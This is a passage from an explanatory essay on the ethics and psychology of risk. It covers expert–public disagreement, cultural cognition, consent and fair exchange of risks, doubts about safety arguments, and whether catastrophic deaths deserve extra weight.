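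Sunstein concedes that experts who consider only the number of lives at stake are "genuinely obtuse". He thinks it reasonable to give special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, that involve special suffering or that fall mainly on children, and he wants policy to follow people's values where these survive reflection. He denies only that these concerns amount to a rival form of rationality, since experts can take account of children or suffering as well as anyone else. He and Slovic therefore disagree mostly about how much of the gap between experts and the public comes from defensible values and how much from errors, which neither has measured.

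### Disagreement within the public

Slovic and Sunstein both compare experts with "the public", but members of the public also disagree with each other. In one of Slovic's surveys, Americans rated many hazards on a four-point scale from "little or no risk" to "high risk". White men gave lower ratings than everyone else to almost every hazard, while white women, nonwhite men and nonwhite women differed little from one another. Researchers call this the white-male effect, though the name is misleading. Sunstein explains that about 30% of the white men caused it by rating nearly every risk as very low, while the other 70% answered much like the rest of the population.

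Those 30% tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative. They were also more likely to deny that technology is destroying nature and to think that future generations can look after themselves.

This could support Sunstein, because educated people may know the figures better. But British women toxicologists also rated risks higher than their male colleagues did, which ignorance of toxicology can't explain. Prosperous white men may instead be calmer because they have fewer risks forced on them and more trust in the institutions that manage risks. Sunstein points out that the survey can't settle this because it asked for ratings, not probabilities. Two people who both believe that a pesticide carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk can still disagree about whether to call that "slight" or "moderate".

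Kahan explains the disagreement through cultural cognition, a theory that borrows from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who sorted people by how they think society should be organized. Kahan and his colleagues place each person on two scales, one running from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. In this theory, people find it easier to believe that behavior they admire is safe and behavior they despise is dangerous. Egalitarians resent the inequality that industry creates, so they readily believe that its products are harmful. Individualists value free markets, so they tend to dismiss the same warnings. They worry more that gun control will leave law-abiding people defenseless. On this view, some white men are calm about guns because they have a hierarchical outlook that links owning a gun with being a father and protector.

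Kahan (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, cites a national survey of 1,800 people in which these worldviews predicted perceptions of various risks better than any other individual characteristic did. Braman, Kahan and Grimmelmann (2005), in *Modeling Facts, Culture, and Cognition in the Gun Debate*, say that worldviews also predicted positions on gun control better than race, sex, region, ideology or party did. But the best predictor can still be weak. In the Norfolk survey by Marris and colleagues, people's broader views of society explained at most 14% of the variation in individual judgments of risk.

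Cultural cognition explains why one neighbor fears a nuclear plant and another doesn't. The EPA's rankings raise a slightly different question, which is why experts as a group are calmer than the public. To answer it, cultural cognition needs a further premise, such as that experts are disproportionately individualist or hierarchical. It also fits poorly with rival rationality, because if egalitarians and individualists fear opposite things, officials have no single set of public values to respect.

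### Kahan and Sunstein on errors of fact

Supporters of the two accounts disagreed over Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, which recommended giving more power over risk regulation to experts shielded from politics. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected that the fears Sunstein calls irrational express people's cultural values. Keeping those fears out of the law, they argued, protects it from mistakes but also detaches it from citizens' ideas of a good society. They admitted that this detachment might be the best argument for Sunstein's program, because it would spare the country a bitter politics in which each group uses safety rules to get its way of life officially endorsed.

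Sunstein (2006) replied in *Misfearing* that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality (the limits on people's information, time and powers of reasoning), not an alternative to it. He argued that much of cultural cognition is social influence, a process he had described earlier in *The Laws of Fear*. Few people have first-hand knowledge of arsenic or global warming, so they adopt the beliefs of people they trust, and like-minded people who talk mainly to each other become more extreme in their existing views. He thought officials should not neglect people's values, but that it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact."

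In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered Sunstein that worldviews pervade expert assessments as well as popular ones, and that a commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular views as products of bounded rationality. Ten years later, the Cultural Cognition Project acknowledged in a retrospective post, *Is cultural cognition an instance of "bounded rationality"?*, that Sunstein's reading had become orthodox in decision science.

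Sunstein is right about factual beliefs taken one at a time. Whether a handgun ban would save lives is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on why anyone believes it. But people's positions may not rest on the beliefs they state. In a survey Kahan cites, 87% of those who opposed more gun control agreed that it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection *even if* gun control greatly reduced crime. If an official corrected these people's view of the crime figures, they would still oppose more gun control. By Sunstein's own standard, the value behind their opposition deserves to be heard, though it may be outvoted.

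### What happens when people learn the odds?

The explanations predict different responses when people are told an accurate probability. It helps to separate what people then believe the probability is from how much protection they want.

| Explanation | Belief about the probability | Wish for protection |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Moves to the correct figure | Moves toward the experts' view |
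| Hidden costs | Moves to the correct figure | Stays high until people see the costs |
| Probability neglect | Moves to the correct figure | Hardly changes |
| Broader values | Moves to the correct figure | Changes with the figure, but still differs from the experts' view |
| Cultural cognition | Moves only in groups that find the figure congenial | Cultural groups move apart |

Only the simplest version of the error explanation predicts that experts and the public will agree once everyone has the right number. If they still disagree, the cause could be values, neglected probabilities or hidden costs, and a researcher would have to vary the probability or reveal the costs to find out which. The cultural explanation makes the most distinctive prediction, based on the Cultural Cognition Project's thesis that "culture is prior to fact", meaning that people can't recognize evidence as settled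 unless doing so is compatible with their cultural identity.

Giving people information about a risk has not reliably brought their judgments closer to those of experts. In experiments by Sandman's team, people feared nuclear waste more than radon even when told that the risks were identical. They were also indifferent to a tenfold change in the risk from the waste, which fits probability neglect better than the idea that they consistently give extra weight to deaths from nuclear waste. Sunstein also reports that discussing a low-probability risk makes people more worried, even when the discussion is mostly apparently trustworthy reassurance.

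The public may disagree with experts partly because people don't believe experts' risk estimates. Slovic asked people how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in a nuclear plant. Bad news lowered trust far more than good news raised it. For example, an accident at a plant in another state lowered trust sharply, while a year without safety problems had little effect.

This asymmetry is more reasonable than it may look. Suppose a local plant has either a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident each year, and residents don't know which. A year without an accident is almost equally likely either way (99.9% against 99%), so residents learn almost nothing from it. An accident is ten times as likely if the higher figure is right, so it should raise their estimate of the risk a lot. An accident at a similar plant in another state is also evidence, though weaker. A resident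 who then doubts the operator's official figure isn't neglecting probability, and repeating the figure won't help.

### The nanotechnology experiments

Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, looked directly for polarization. They chose nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, because few people already had an opinion about it. Over 80% of respondents had heard little or nothing about it.

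The experiment took place online in December 2006 with 1,862 American adults. About 1,500 read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles. Everyone then rated the expected risks against the benefits on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

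| Group | Definition only | Benefits and risks described | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

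Information made no difference to the average, but it separated the cultural groups in the directions the theory predicts. Braman and colleagues say the results "strongly confirmed" the polarization hypothesis, which overstates the evidence. The largest cultural gap among people who read the full text, between hierarchical individualists and hierarchical communitarians, was 0.34 on a scale that spans three points. Only the hierarchical communitarians leaned toward the risks on average, and only slightly. The statistical tests were one-tailed, so they looked for differences only in the predicted direction, which makes significance easier to reach. Even so, the divergence between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

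Race mattered more than worldview in the same data. The gap between white and Black participants was 0.35 among people who read only the definition and 0.74 among those who read the full text. The second figure is rough because probably only a few dozen Black participants read the full text. Braman and colleagues consider the racial gap consistent with their theory because race correlates with worldview. The gap could equally reflect differences in trust, which Sunstein suggested as a cause of the white-male effect.

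The experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that knowledge reduces fear. Among people who read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. This gap doesn't show that learning about nanotechnology reassures people, because the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, which knowledge of nanotechnology wouldn't explain. Individualists were more likely both to have read about the subject and to be relaxed about technological risks. When other better-informed people, including experts, are less afraid, their knowledge may not be the reason either.

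The text contained no probabilities. Its wording was that some materials "may be harmful", which let each reader dwell on whichever paragraph they found more convincing. People might find it much harder to disagree about a figure such as one in a million. A proper test of the question would give the same figure to people with different worldviews, then ask them what they believe the probability is and how much protection they want.

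Kahan also argues that if emotion were only a substitute for information, it should matter less as people learn more. But *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, a survey of 1,850 people by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, found that feelings about nanotechnology influenced judgments more among people who knew more about it. Kahan thinks people need some information before they can use their emotions to judge what a technology means for their values. He admits that the study is not conclusive. It seems to draw on the same survey as the polarization experiment, so the two don't independently confirm each other. Sunstein could also reply that people who know almost nothing about a subject have only faint feelings about it, which predict little.

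*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* describes a later experiment in which Braman, Kahan and colleagues varied who argued each side to some 1,600 adults. Participants divided along the usual lines when an advocate who seemed to share their values argued for the view they were already inclined to accept, and an advocate with opposing values argued against it. When the advocates swapped positions, participants took the view of the risks opposite to the one their group normally holds. The polarization disappeared when advocates' values had no consistent relationship to their positions.

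This is encouraging for anyone who has to explain a risk to a divided public, but it weakens the claim that risk beliefs express people's deepest values. If individualists will call a technology dangerous because a fellow individualist does, they are using the speaker as a guide to the facts, which is close to Sunstein's account of social influence. That may be a sensible shortcut for someone with no time to study toxicology, but the resulting beliefs depend on who happened to speak first.

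### Are experts any different?

If features such as dread drive the judgments of anyone who lacks detailed knowledge, experts should judge hazards outside their own field as laypeople do. The expert ratings from Slovic's 1979 study are some evidence that they don't. The experts rated 30 hazards, from power mowers to nuclear power, and nobody can be a specialist in all of them. Yet their ratings followed annual deaths very closely, though this may show only that they took "risk" to mean deaths and knew the approximate tolls. A harder test would use hazards for which no death toll exists and compare, say, nuclear engineers' ratings of pesticides with toxicologists' ratings.

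Outside influences affect experts' judgments even within their own field. Slovic found that toxicologists who worked for industry were far more optimistic about chemical risks than those who worked for governments or universities. He calls this affiliation bias, though the difference may partly arise because optimists are more willing to work for chemical companies. Among British toxicologists, women rated risks higher than men did. In a passage Kahan quotes, Slovic concludes that feelings and political outlook seem to influence scientists' evaluations of risk "in much the same way as they influence the public's perceptions".

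"In much the same way" does not mean to the same degree. Sunstein observes that toxicologists differ much less from one another than from laypeople, and that toxicologists of every affiliation mostly agree on basic questions, such as whether any exposure to a carcinogen is likely to cause cancer. An official who suspects bias in an industry estimate of a pesticide's danger therefore has good reason to consult a university toxicologist as well, but polling the public would not give a better estimate.

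## Is a risk worse when it is imposed, uncontrollable or poorly understood?

Knowing exactly how many people a pesticide will kill would not settle whether it matters that they never agreed to eat it. Slovic believes that public fears reflect legitimate concerns. Defending that belief requires explaining why each feature on the rating scales justifies giving people more protection, even when the chance of death is the same. Surveys can't provide that explanation because they show only what people mind.

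### Starr's factor of 1,000

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr plotted the death rates of activities against their estimated benefits. He drew one curve through the voluntary activities and another through the involuntary ones, and the voluntary curve was about 1,000 times higher. This gap looks like a measure of how much choice matters. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

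Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's own data. The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Without it, the best curve through the other three rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, while the voluntary curve rose with the power of 1.8. Two such curves can't stay a fixed distance apart. If voluntary risks are 1,000 times higher at one level of benefit, then at twice that benefit the ratio shrinks by a factor of:

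2⁶ / 2^1.8 ≈ 18.4

That leaves a ratio of about 54, and the curves cross at a little over five times the original benefit. The new curves are no more reliable than the old ones, because moving a single point would change them drastically. For example, Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but Otway and Cohen show that another reasonable method gives $100.

How Starr sorted activities into voluntary and involuntary matters more for the moral question than the curves do. He counted driving and flying as involuntary, though people in the 2013 survey rated commercial aviation as more voluntary than not. If both are voluntary, the involuntary curve contains only electric power and one misplaced point.

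Otway and Cohen also doubt that death records can reveal preferences, since people respond to risks as they perceive them, often with poor information. They accept that choice and personal control affect which risks people tolerate, and they credit Starr with stating proper caveats, but they dispute his number. Even a reliable number would measure the risks people have put up with, which may be very different from the risks others are entitled to impose on them.

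### Consent and fair exchange

Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) starts from the idea that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others. The right can't be absolute, because anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance of death for everyone who lives there, and a ban on all such acts would end social life. The difficulty is deciding when something overrides the right.

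Requiring everyone's permission doesn't work, because it gives each person a veto. You could stop your neighbor from driving, and she could stop you from heating your house with coal. Letting the right lapse below some probability of harm seems more practical, but the philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that people who believe in such rights think even stealing a pin violates them. If no harm is too small to count, it is hard to see why some probabilities of harm would be.

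Hansson then rejects a rule allowing any risk whose total benefits outweigh it, because that would let a company endanger one person to enrich another. He also rejects requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it, because that would forbid a stranger's drive across town, which does nothing for the pedestrians along the way. He proposes that people exchange risks instead. You accept the risk from my driving, I accept the risk from yours, and both of us are better off than if nobody drove. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone who lives beside one factory may use the products of a second, whose neighbors use the products of the first.

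An exchange can be unfair even if it benefits everyone. Hansson imagines a society in which one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore concludes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and "equitable" is vague enough that two honest people could add up the same exchanges and disagree about whether a particular person had received a fair share. The rule still explains why imposing a risk could matter apart from the probability of death. An official following it has to show why it is acceptable for this particular person to bear the risk, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires showing that the risk is worth taking.

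### Is anything wholly involuntary?

In *Bad Deaths*, Sunstein (1997) presents evidence that people will pay extra to avoid deaths that are especially dreaded, uncontrollable, involuntary or unfairly distributed. He thinks some of these judgments come from confusion. People face few causes of death wholly involuntarily, and for most hazards the real issue is what it would cost to control them. On this view, an "involuntary" risk is usually one that people don't know about or can avoid only at a high price. A city dweller can escape polluted air by moving to the mountains, so the useful question is what the move would cost her, not whether she breathes the air voluntarily.

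The approach works well for driving. A retired man who drives on Sundays can avoid the danger by staying at home, but a nurse who works nights in a town without buses would have to give up her job. Starr put both in the same category. Driving is also Hansson's model of a fair exchange, but it is less fair than he suggests, because a person too poor to own a car breathes the exhaust and may be hit crossing the road without putting drivers at any risk in return.

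Neither account gives airline passengers much claim to extra protection, because they get the trip they paid for and most of them could stay at home. People under the flight path are in a different position because they did not choose the flight. In November 2025, a UPS plane crashed at Louisville and killed 12 people on the ground.

Living near a chemical plant is the hardest case. Suppose that three families face the same annual risk from one. The first bought a cheap house there after reading about the emissions. The second and third already lived there when the company built the plant, but only the second knows about the emissions. Sunstein's approach explains the third family's complaint, because they lacked information. It can also distinguish the first two families, even though both know the risk and would now have to pay to move, if the cost of avoidance is measured from the moment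 of choice. The first family could have avoided the plant by buying a different house, whereas the second would have had to move. Hansson reaches the same verdict for a different reason, which is that the first family got a discount in exchange for the risk and the second got nothing.

The two accounts differ when no one is responsible for the hazard. For example, one house might have radon in the basement and another an equally dangerous gas that leaks from a factory. The owners have the same information and would pay the same amount to be safe. An account based on information and cost treats these cases alike, but Hansson's right applies only to the second, because it is a right against other people. The philosopher Wolff similarly argues that risk assessments should treat the cause of a hazard as a primary variable.

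That difference is a good reason to make the factory pay for its own repairs, but a much weaker reason to think a death from the leak is worse than a death from radon. If an agency could use its budget to prevent either ten radon deaths or five factory deaths, the factory's wrongdoing would hardly justify letting five more people die. Whether a risk is imposed should therefore mainly affect who pays for protection, and only modestly affect how much protection the public buys.

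Giving too much weight to whether people chose a risk would also be dangerous. If we used Starr's ratio as a moral weight, preventing one imposed death would count as much as preventing 1,000 deaths among drivers, skiers and smokers. *Risk Within Reason* argues that society already puts too little effort into addressing voluntary risks, such as those from cars and diet, and often gives too much weight to frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate.

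### Real control and the feeling of control

A driver feels safer than an airline passenger, and that feeling is partly accurate because she can stay sober, slow down in the rain and wear a seat belt. The average death rate for driving includes people who do none of this, so her own risk is probably lower than average. But a good estimate of her probability of death would already include the effect of her control, and anyone who then treated lack of control as a separate reason to fear flying would be counting it twice.

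Much of the feeling of control has nothing to do with safety. A driver can't do anything about a truck that crosses into her lane. An airline passenger who took over from the pilot would have more control but would be far more likely to die. Her safety depends on the skill of whoever is flying, so she is safer without control.

Control does matter in one way that the probability of harm doesn't capture, because it lets people decide how much to reduce a risk. A driver can leave ten minutes earlier and go more slowly, while someone who lives beside a plant has to persuade the owner, a regulator or a court. This is close to Sunstein's point about the cost of avoiding a risk. It supports giving the neighbor a say in how the plant operates, but not spending more on everything that makes people feel helpless.

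### Who bears the risk and who benefits

An unequal split of risks and benefits is a different complaint from lack of choice. Hansson describes a polluting plant in Sweden whose economic benefits to the country outweigh its total health risks. The neighbors bear all of the health risk but receive only a small share of the benefits. Some invented figures show how large the gap can be. Suppose that the plant is worth $50 a year to each of 10 million Swedes and gives each of 1,000 neighbors a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death. At $10 million per statistical life, the calculation looks like this:

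| | Annual benefit | Annual cost of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | $500 million | $1 million |
| One neighbor | $50 | $1,000 |

The plant's benefits are 500 times its costs, but it leaves every neighbor worse off. Telling the neighbors the odds would not remove their complaint, because they would still bear the risk without compensation. Their consent might not remove it either, if they live there because they can't afford to live anywhere else.

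The country could pay each neighbor $1,000 a year and still keep $499 million of the benefit, which would address much of the neighbors' complaint without preventing any deaths. Unfair distribution is therefore a reason to do something, but not always a reason to make the plant safer. Cutting emissions is the natural remedy when nobody is willing to pay, or when the neighbors would accept the money only because they are desperate.

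Sunstein largely agrees with Hansson here. *Bad Deaths* includes unfair distribution among the few features that deserve special attention, along with large effects on third parties and unusual suffering before death. Slovic and Weber (2002), in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events*, add that an official can't avoid the question by counting deaths, because that is also a value judgment. It treats people who chose an activity and benefited from it the same as people who did neither.

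Some evidence suggests that the public cares more about whether a hazard's risks and benefits fall on different people than about whether the risk is voluntary. Gregory and Mendelsohn had suggested that voluntariness was a proxy for fairness or personal benefit. In their main analysis, a mismatch between who bore the risks and who benefited had no significant effect. When they repeated the analysis with each seven-point scale reduced to three levels, hazards with this mismatch scored significantly higher on both dread and perceived risk, while voluntariness still had almost no effect. The finding therefore depends on how they coded the answers.

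Fairness can also conflict with saving lives. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 residents a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas means 10. Hansson argues that a rational person may still refuse to send the repairman, to avoid treating one individual unfairly, though that is a lot to ask of the residents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk has a version that is easier to accept, with a choice between a 90% chance of death for one person and a 1% chance for each of 100 people. Spreading the risk then raises the expected deaths only from 0.9 to 1.

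Most of the objection to sending the repairman disappears if he volunteers, even though the probabilities stay the same. This is the clearest sign that consent matters in itself.

### Unfamiliar to the public, or unknown to science?

The unknown-risk factor combines ratings of how well the people exposed to a hazard understand it and how well scientists understand it, although the two ratings have very different implications.

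A patient may not know how much radiation a dental X-ray delivers, while radiologists know the dose precisely. Her ignorance doesn't make their estimate less reliable, but she can't consent to a risk she has never heard of, and the remedy is to tell her about it. When scientists themselves don't understand a hazard, the main problem is that their low estimate may be wrong, and telling the public everything they know won't fix that.

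The effect can be very large. Suppose that engineers have 90% confidence in a model that puts the chance of an accident at one in a million. They give the remaining 10% to a rival model, in which the chance is 1%. The overall probability is:

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0010009 ≈ 0.1%

This is about 1,000 times the first model's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the rival model. If the first model had given one in a billion, the total would still be about 0.1%.

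Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the general argument. A calculated probability is correct only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Ord and colleagues imagine a report in which that probability is one in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000 if it were, the overall probability is just over one in a million.

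They offer some evidence that flaws are at least this common. Journals retract only about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. As a result, the actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

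Their example from particle physics is more ambiguous. A 1999 analysis concluded that the chance of an American collider creating a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would imply a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate, however, was below one in a trillion, so the flaw in the argument did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

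### Can doubt justify any fear?

Someone who is already afraid of anything at all can use this formula to justify the fear by choosing a suitable value for P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the experts are wrong. There is seldom any good evidence about that value. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In the example of the two models, if the rival model gives one in a million instead of 1%, the thousandfold increase disappears. If it gives 50%, the overall probability rises to 5%.

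Ord and colleagues discuss an extreme version of this problem, which is whether their argument forbids dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that it doesn't, because there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two doubts cancel out. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, similarly argues against strict demands for proof of safety, since every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A person who doubts the official figures for a nuclear plant should be equally willing to doubt the figures for the coal plant that would replace it.

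The cancellation fails when only one side has a plausible mechanism, and the size of the claimed disaster can then outweigh every other consideration. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an article on AI risk, discusses this worry, usually called "Pascal's mugging": if tiny probabilities matter, a large enough imagined catastrophe could justify prohibiting almost anything. It replies that the objection is irrelevant when the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for those hazards, but it doesn't resolve the problem for one-in-a-million risks.

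A second safety argument that doesn't depend on the first gives better protection against invented numbers. If two arguments each have an independent 10% chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only 1% of the time. In the example of the two models, the overall probability then falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. Physicists took this approach with the Large Hadron Collider, arguing first that any black holes it made would decay rapidly. They also argued that if stable black holes could quickly consume the Earth, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Even so, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that the upper limit on the collider's risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

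This kind of doubt supports some fears much better than others. It doesn't support a fear of flying or driving, because those death rates come from counting crashes over a very large number of trips and don't depend on any theory of how planes or cars fail. Someone who lives beside a new type of reactor has a much better case, since its accident rate has only been calculated. Hansson writes that for a layperson, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the dominant part of the risk. He gives the example of a revolver he has checked and found empty. He would say that he *knew* it was unloaded, but he still wouldn't let anyone point it at his head and pull the trigger.

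Such distrust can look like probability neglect. Suppose the reactor's neighbor is 90% confident in the official figure and thinks the risk is 1% if the officials are wrong. When the official figure rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, her overall estimate rises only from 0.1001% to 0.1009%. She would pay practically the same amount to avoid either risk, even though she is using probabilities correctly. This might explain why some responses to nuclear waste in the experiments by Sandman's team barely changed with the stated risk. It is less likely to explain the results of the electric shock experiments, where people had little reason to doubt the stated odds.

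### Emotions as evidence

People rarely apply Hansson's rules to discover that a risk is unfair; more often they get angry. The philosopher Sabine Roeser, in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), argues that such feelings can be a source of moral knowledge. In her view, an emotion includes a judgment. Guilt, for instance, is both a painful feeling and a belief that one has done something wrong. Fear, sympathy and compassion can likewise make people aware of unfairness or a loss of autonomy that a cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

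Roeser relies partly on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients whose brain injuries had left them unable to feel emotions. The patients did as well as before on IQ tests and still knew in the abstract that lying and stealing were wrong. But they became rude and inconsiderate, couldn't make moral judgments in concrete situations, and took gambles that other people would refuse.

In *Ethical intuitions about risks*, Roeser accepts that intuition is a bad guide to the size of a risk and defends it only as a guide to whether the risk is morally acceptable. In a later talk, Roeser (2019) proposed that statistics should inform people's emotions, to prevent probability neglect, and that emotions should inform decisions, to prevent what she calls "complexity neglect". She also warns that fear and disgust may come from stereotypes or phobias, and suggests that people use sympathy and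 compassion to examine their first reactions.

The most serious difficulty is telling when an emotion is right. Someone who mistakes a color in poor light can look again in daylight, but there is no similar way to check indignation. Egalitarians and individualists are often alarmed by opposite things, and each group feels it is seeing a real wrong. Sympathy doesn't resolve the disagreement, because one person will sympathize with the families who breathe a plant's fumes and another with the workers who would lose their jobs if it closed. Damasio's patients are evidence that people without emotions judge badly, but that doesn't show that any particular emotion is accurate.

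Feelings also affect estimates of risk, not just the judgments on the moral side of Roeser's distinction. In the experiment by Slovic and his colleagues, people who learned that a technology was more useful lowered their estimate of its risks. A resident who is angry that a plant's profits go elsewhere may overestimate its dangers for the same reason, and may be unable to tell which part of the anger is about fairness.

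Emotions are therefore more useful for raising a complaint than for proving it. If the plant's neighbors are furious, an official has good reason to find out who bears the risk, who gets the money and whether anyone asked the neighbors first. Someone with no feelings about the plant could check the answers, which may show that the neighbors have a strong case regardless of their anger. But if the neighbors knew about the emissions, bought their houses at a discount and share in the profits, their anger is not evidence of unfairness, although their distress may still be a harm that a government should consider.

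## Are many deaths at once worse than the same number spread out?

The neighbors of a chemical plant may be angry about who profits from it, but they may also fear an explosion that kills everyone on their street at once. In most studies, catastrophic potential is part of the dread factor. It is hard to tell from real hazards whether it deserves separate weight, because hazards that can kill thousands at once, such as nuclear power, also tend to be involuntary and hard to control. A better test is to compare two hypothetical hazards with the same expected deaths.

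One hazard kills exactly 100 people a year, in 100 separate accidents. The other has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people at once, and otherwise kills nobody. Its expected deaths are:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 a year

Over a century, the separate accidents kill 10,000 people. The catastrophe has about a 99% chance of never happening in that time and a 1% chance of killing a million.

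Under a rule that counts expected deaths, the two hazards are equally bad. To give large accidents more weight, some analysts raise the death toll of each accident to a power greater than 1 before multiplying by the probability. With a power of 1.2, the scores are:

Separate accidents: 100 × 1^1.2 = 100

Catastrophe: 1/10,000 × 1,000,000^1.2 ≈ 1,585

A government that followed this rule would pay about 16 times as much to remove the catastrophe. A power below 1 has the opposite effect. In their review *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) report that a power of 0.84 best fitted people's choices about road accidents in one experiment. With that power, the catastrophe scores 11, about a ninth as much as the separate accidents.

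The scores also depend on what counts as one event. If analysts raise the year's total death toll to the power of 1.2, instead of each accident's toll, the 100 separate deaths score 251, and the catastrophe is only about six times as bad.

### What else a catastrophe destroys

The argument for giving large disasters extra weight is that they do more harm to the survivors. If a million people in one region died in a day, hospitals would lose nurses just when they needed them most, and many children would lose both parents. The dead would include engineers and builders who could have repaired the damage. Some towns might never recover from losing most of their residents, although they could have replaced one in a hundred.

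Sunstein applies this reasoning to three environmental problems, in an example that Rheinberger and Treich discuss. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. All three have 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the threat to 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time. He argues that losing them would harm society much more than a million times as much as losing 200.

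Part of that extra harm is more deaths. If the collapse of hospitals and food supplies killed another 500,000 people, the catastrophe in the opening example would have 150 expected deaths a year instead of 100. An official could then see that it was worse without giving extra weight to deaths that happen together. Once all the deaths are counted, only other losses, such as ruined institutions, justify giving the catastrophe more weight.

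These reasons also do not apply to every large accident. A train crash that kills thirty people leaves a city's hospitals working. A million deaths in one city could destroy it, while a million deaths spread evenly over a country of 340 million would be about 0.3% of each town's population. The power formula does not account for these differences. With a power of 1.2, a tenfold rise in the death toll always counts as about 16 times as bad, whether from 1 to 10 or from 100,000 to a million.

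The main argument against giving catastrophes extra weight is that each victim loses as much either way. If all 340 million residents are equally exposed to both hazards, each person has an annual chance of about 0.3 in a million of dying from either one. Someone who cares only about surviving has no reason to pay more to remove the catastrophic hazard than the other one. Rheinberger and Treich point out that any method based only on each person's own prospects is neutral about catastrophes. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral too. At $10 million per statistical life, it values removing either hazard at $1 billion a year.

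This argument is right about the victims but omits the effects on survivors. Most people who live through a year of separate accidents carry on as before, while survivors of the catastrophe may have lost their work, their doctor and their family.

But dying together is not always worse. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If each takes a different plane, one will certainly die and the others will mourn. If they all take the same plane, they have a 75% chance of all surviving and a 25% chance of all dying. Schelling thought they should fly together. The US president and vice president fly separately, because the country wants at least one of them alive. Each person's chance of dying is the same whether they travel together or apart, so the right choice depends on what the survivors would lose.

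### Avoiding catastrophe or sharing risk

A government that tries to avoid catastrophes may have to treat people less equally. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that the two aims conflict. The simplest illustration has two people and, in every row below, one expected death:

| Situation | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person is certain to die and the other is safe | 0% | 100% | 0% |
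| Each has a separate 50% chance of dying | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin toss decides which of them dies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One coin toss decides whether both die | 50% | 0% | 50% |

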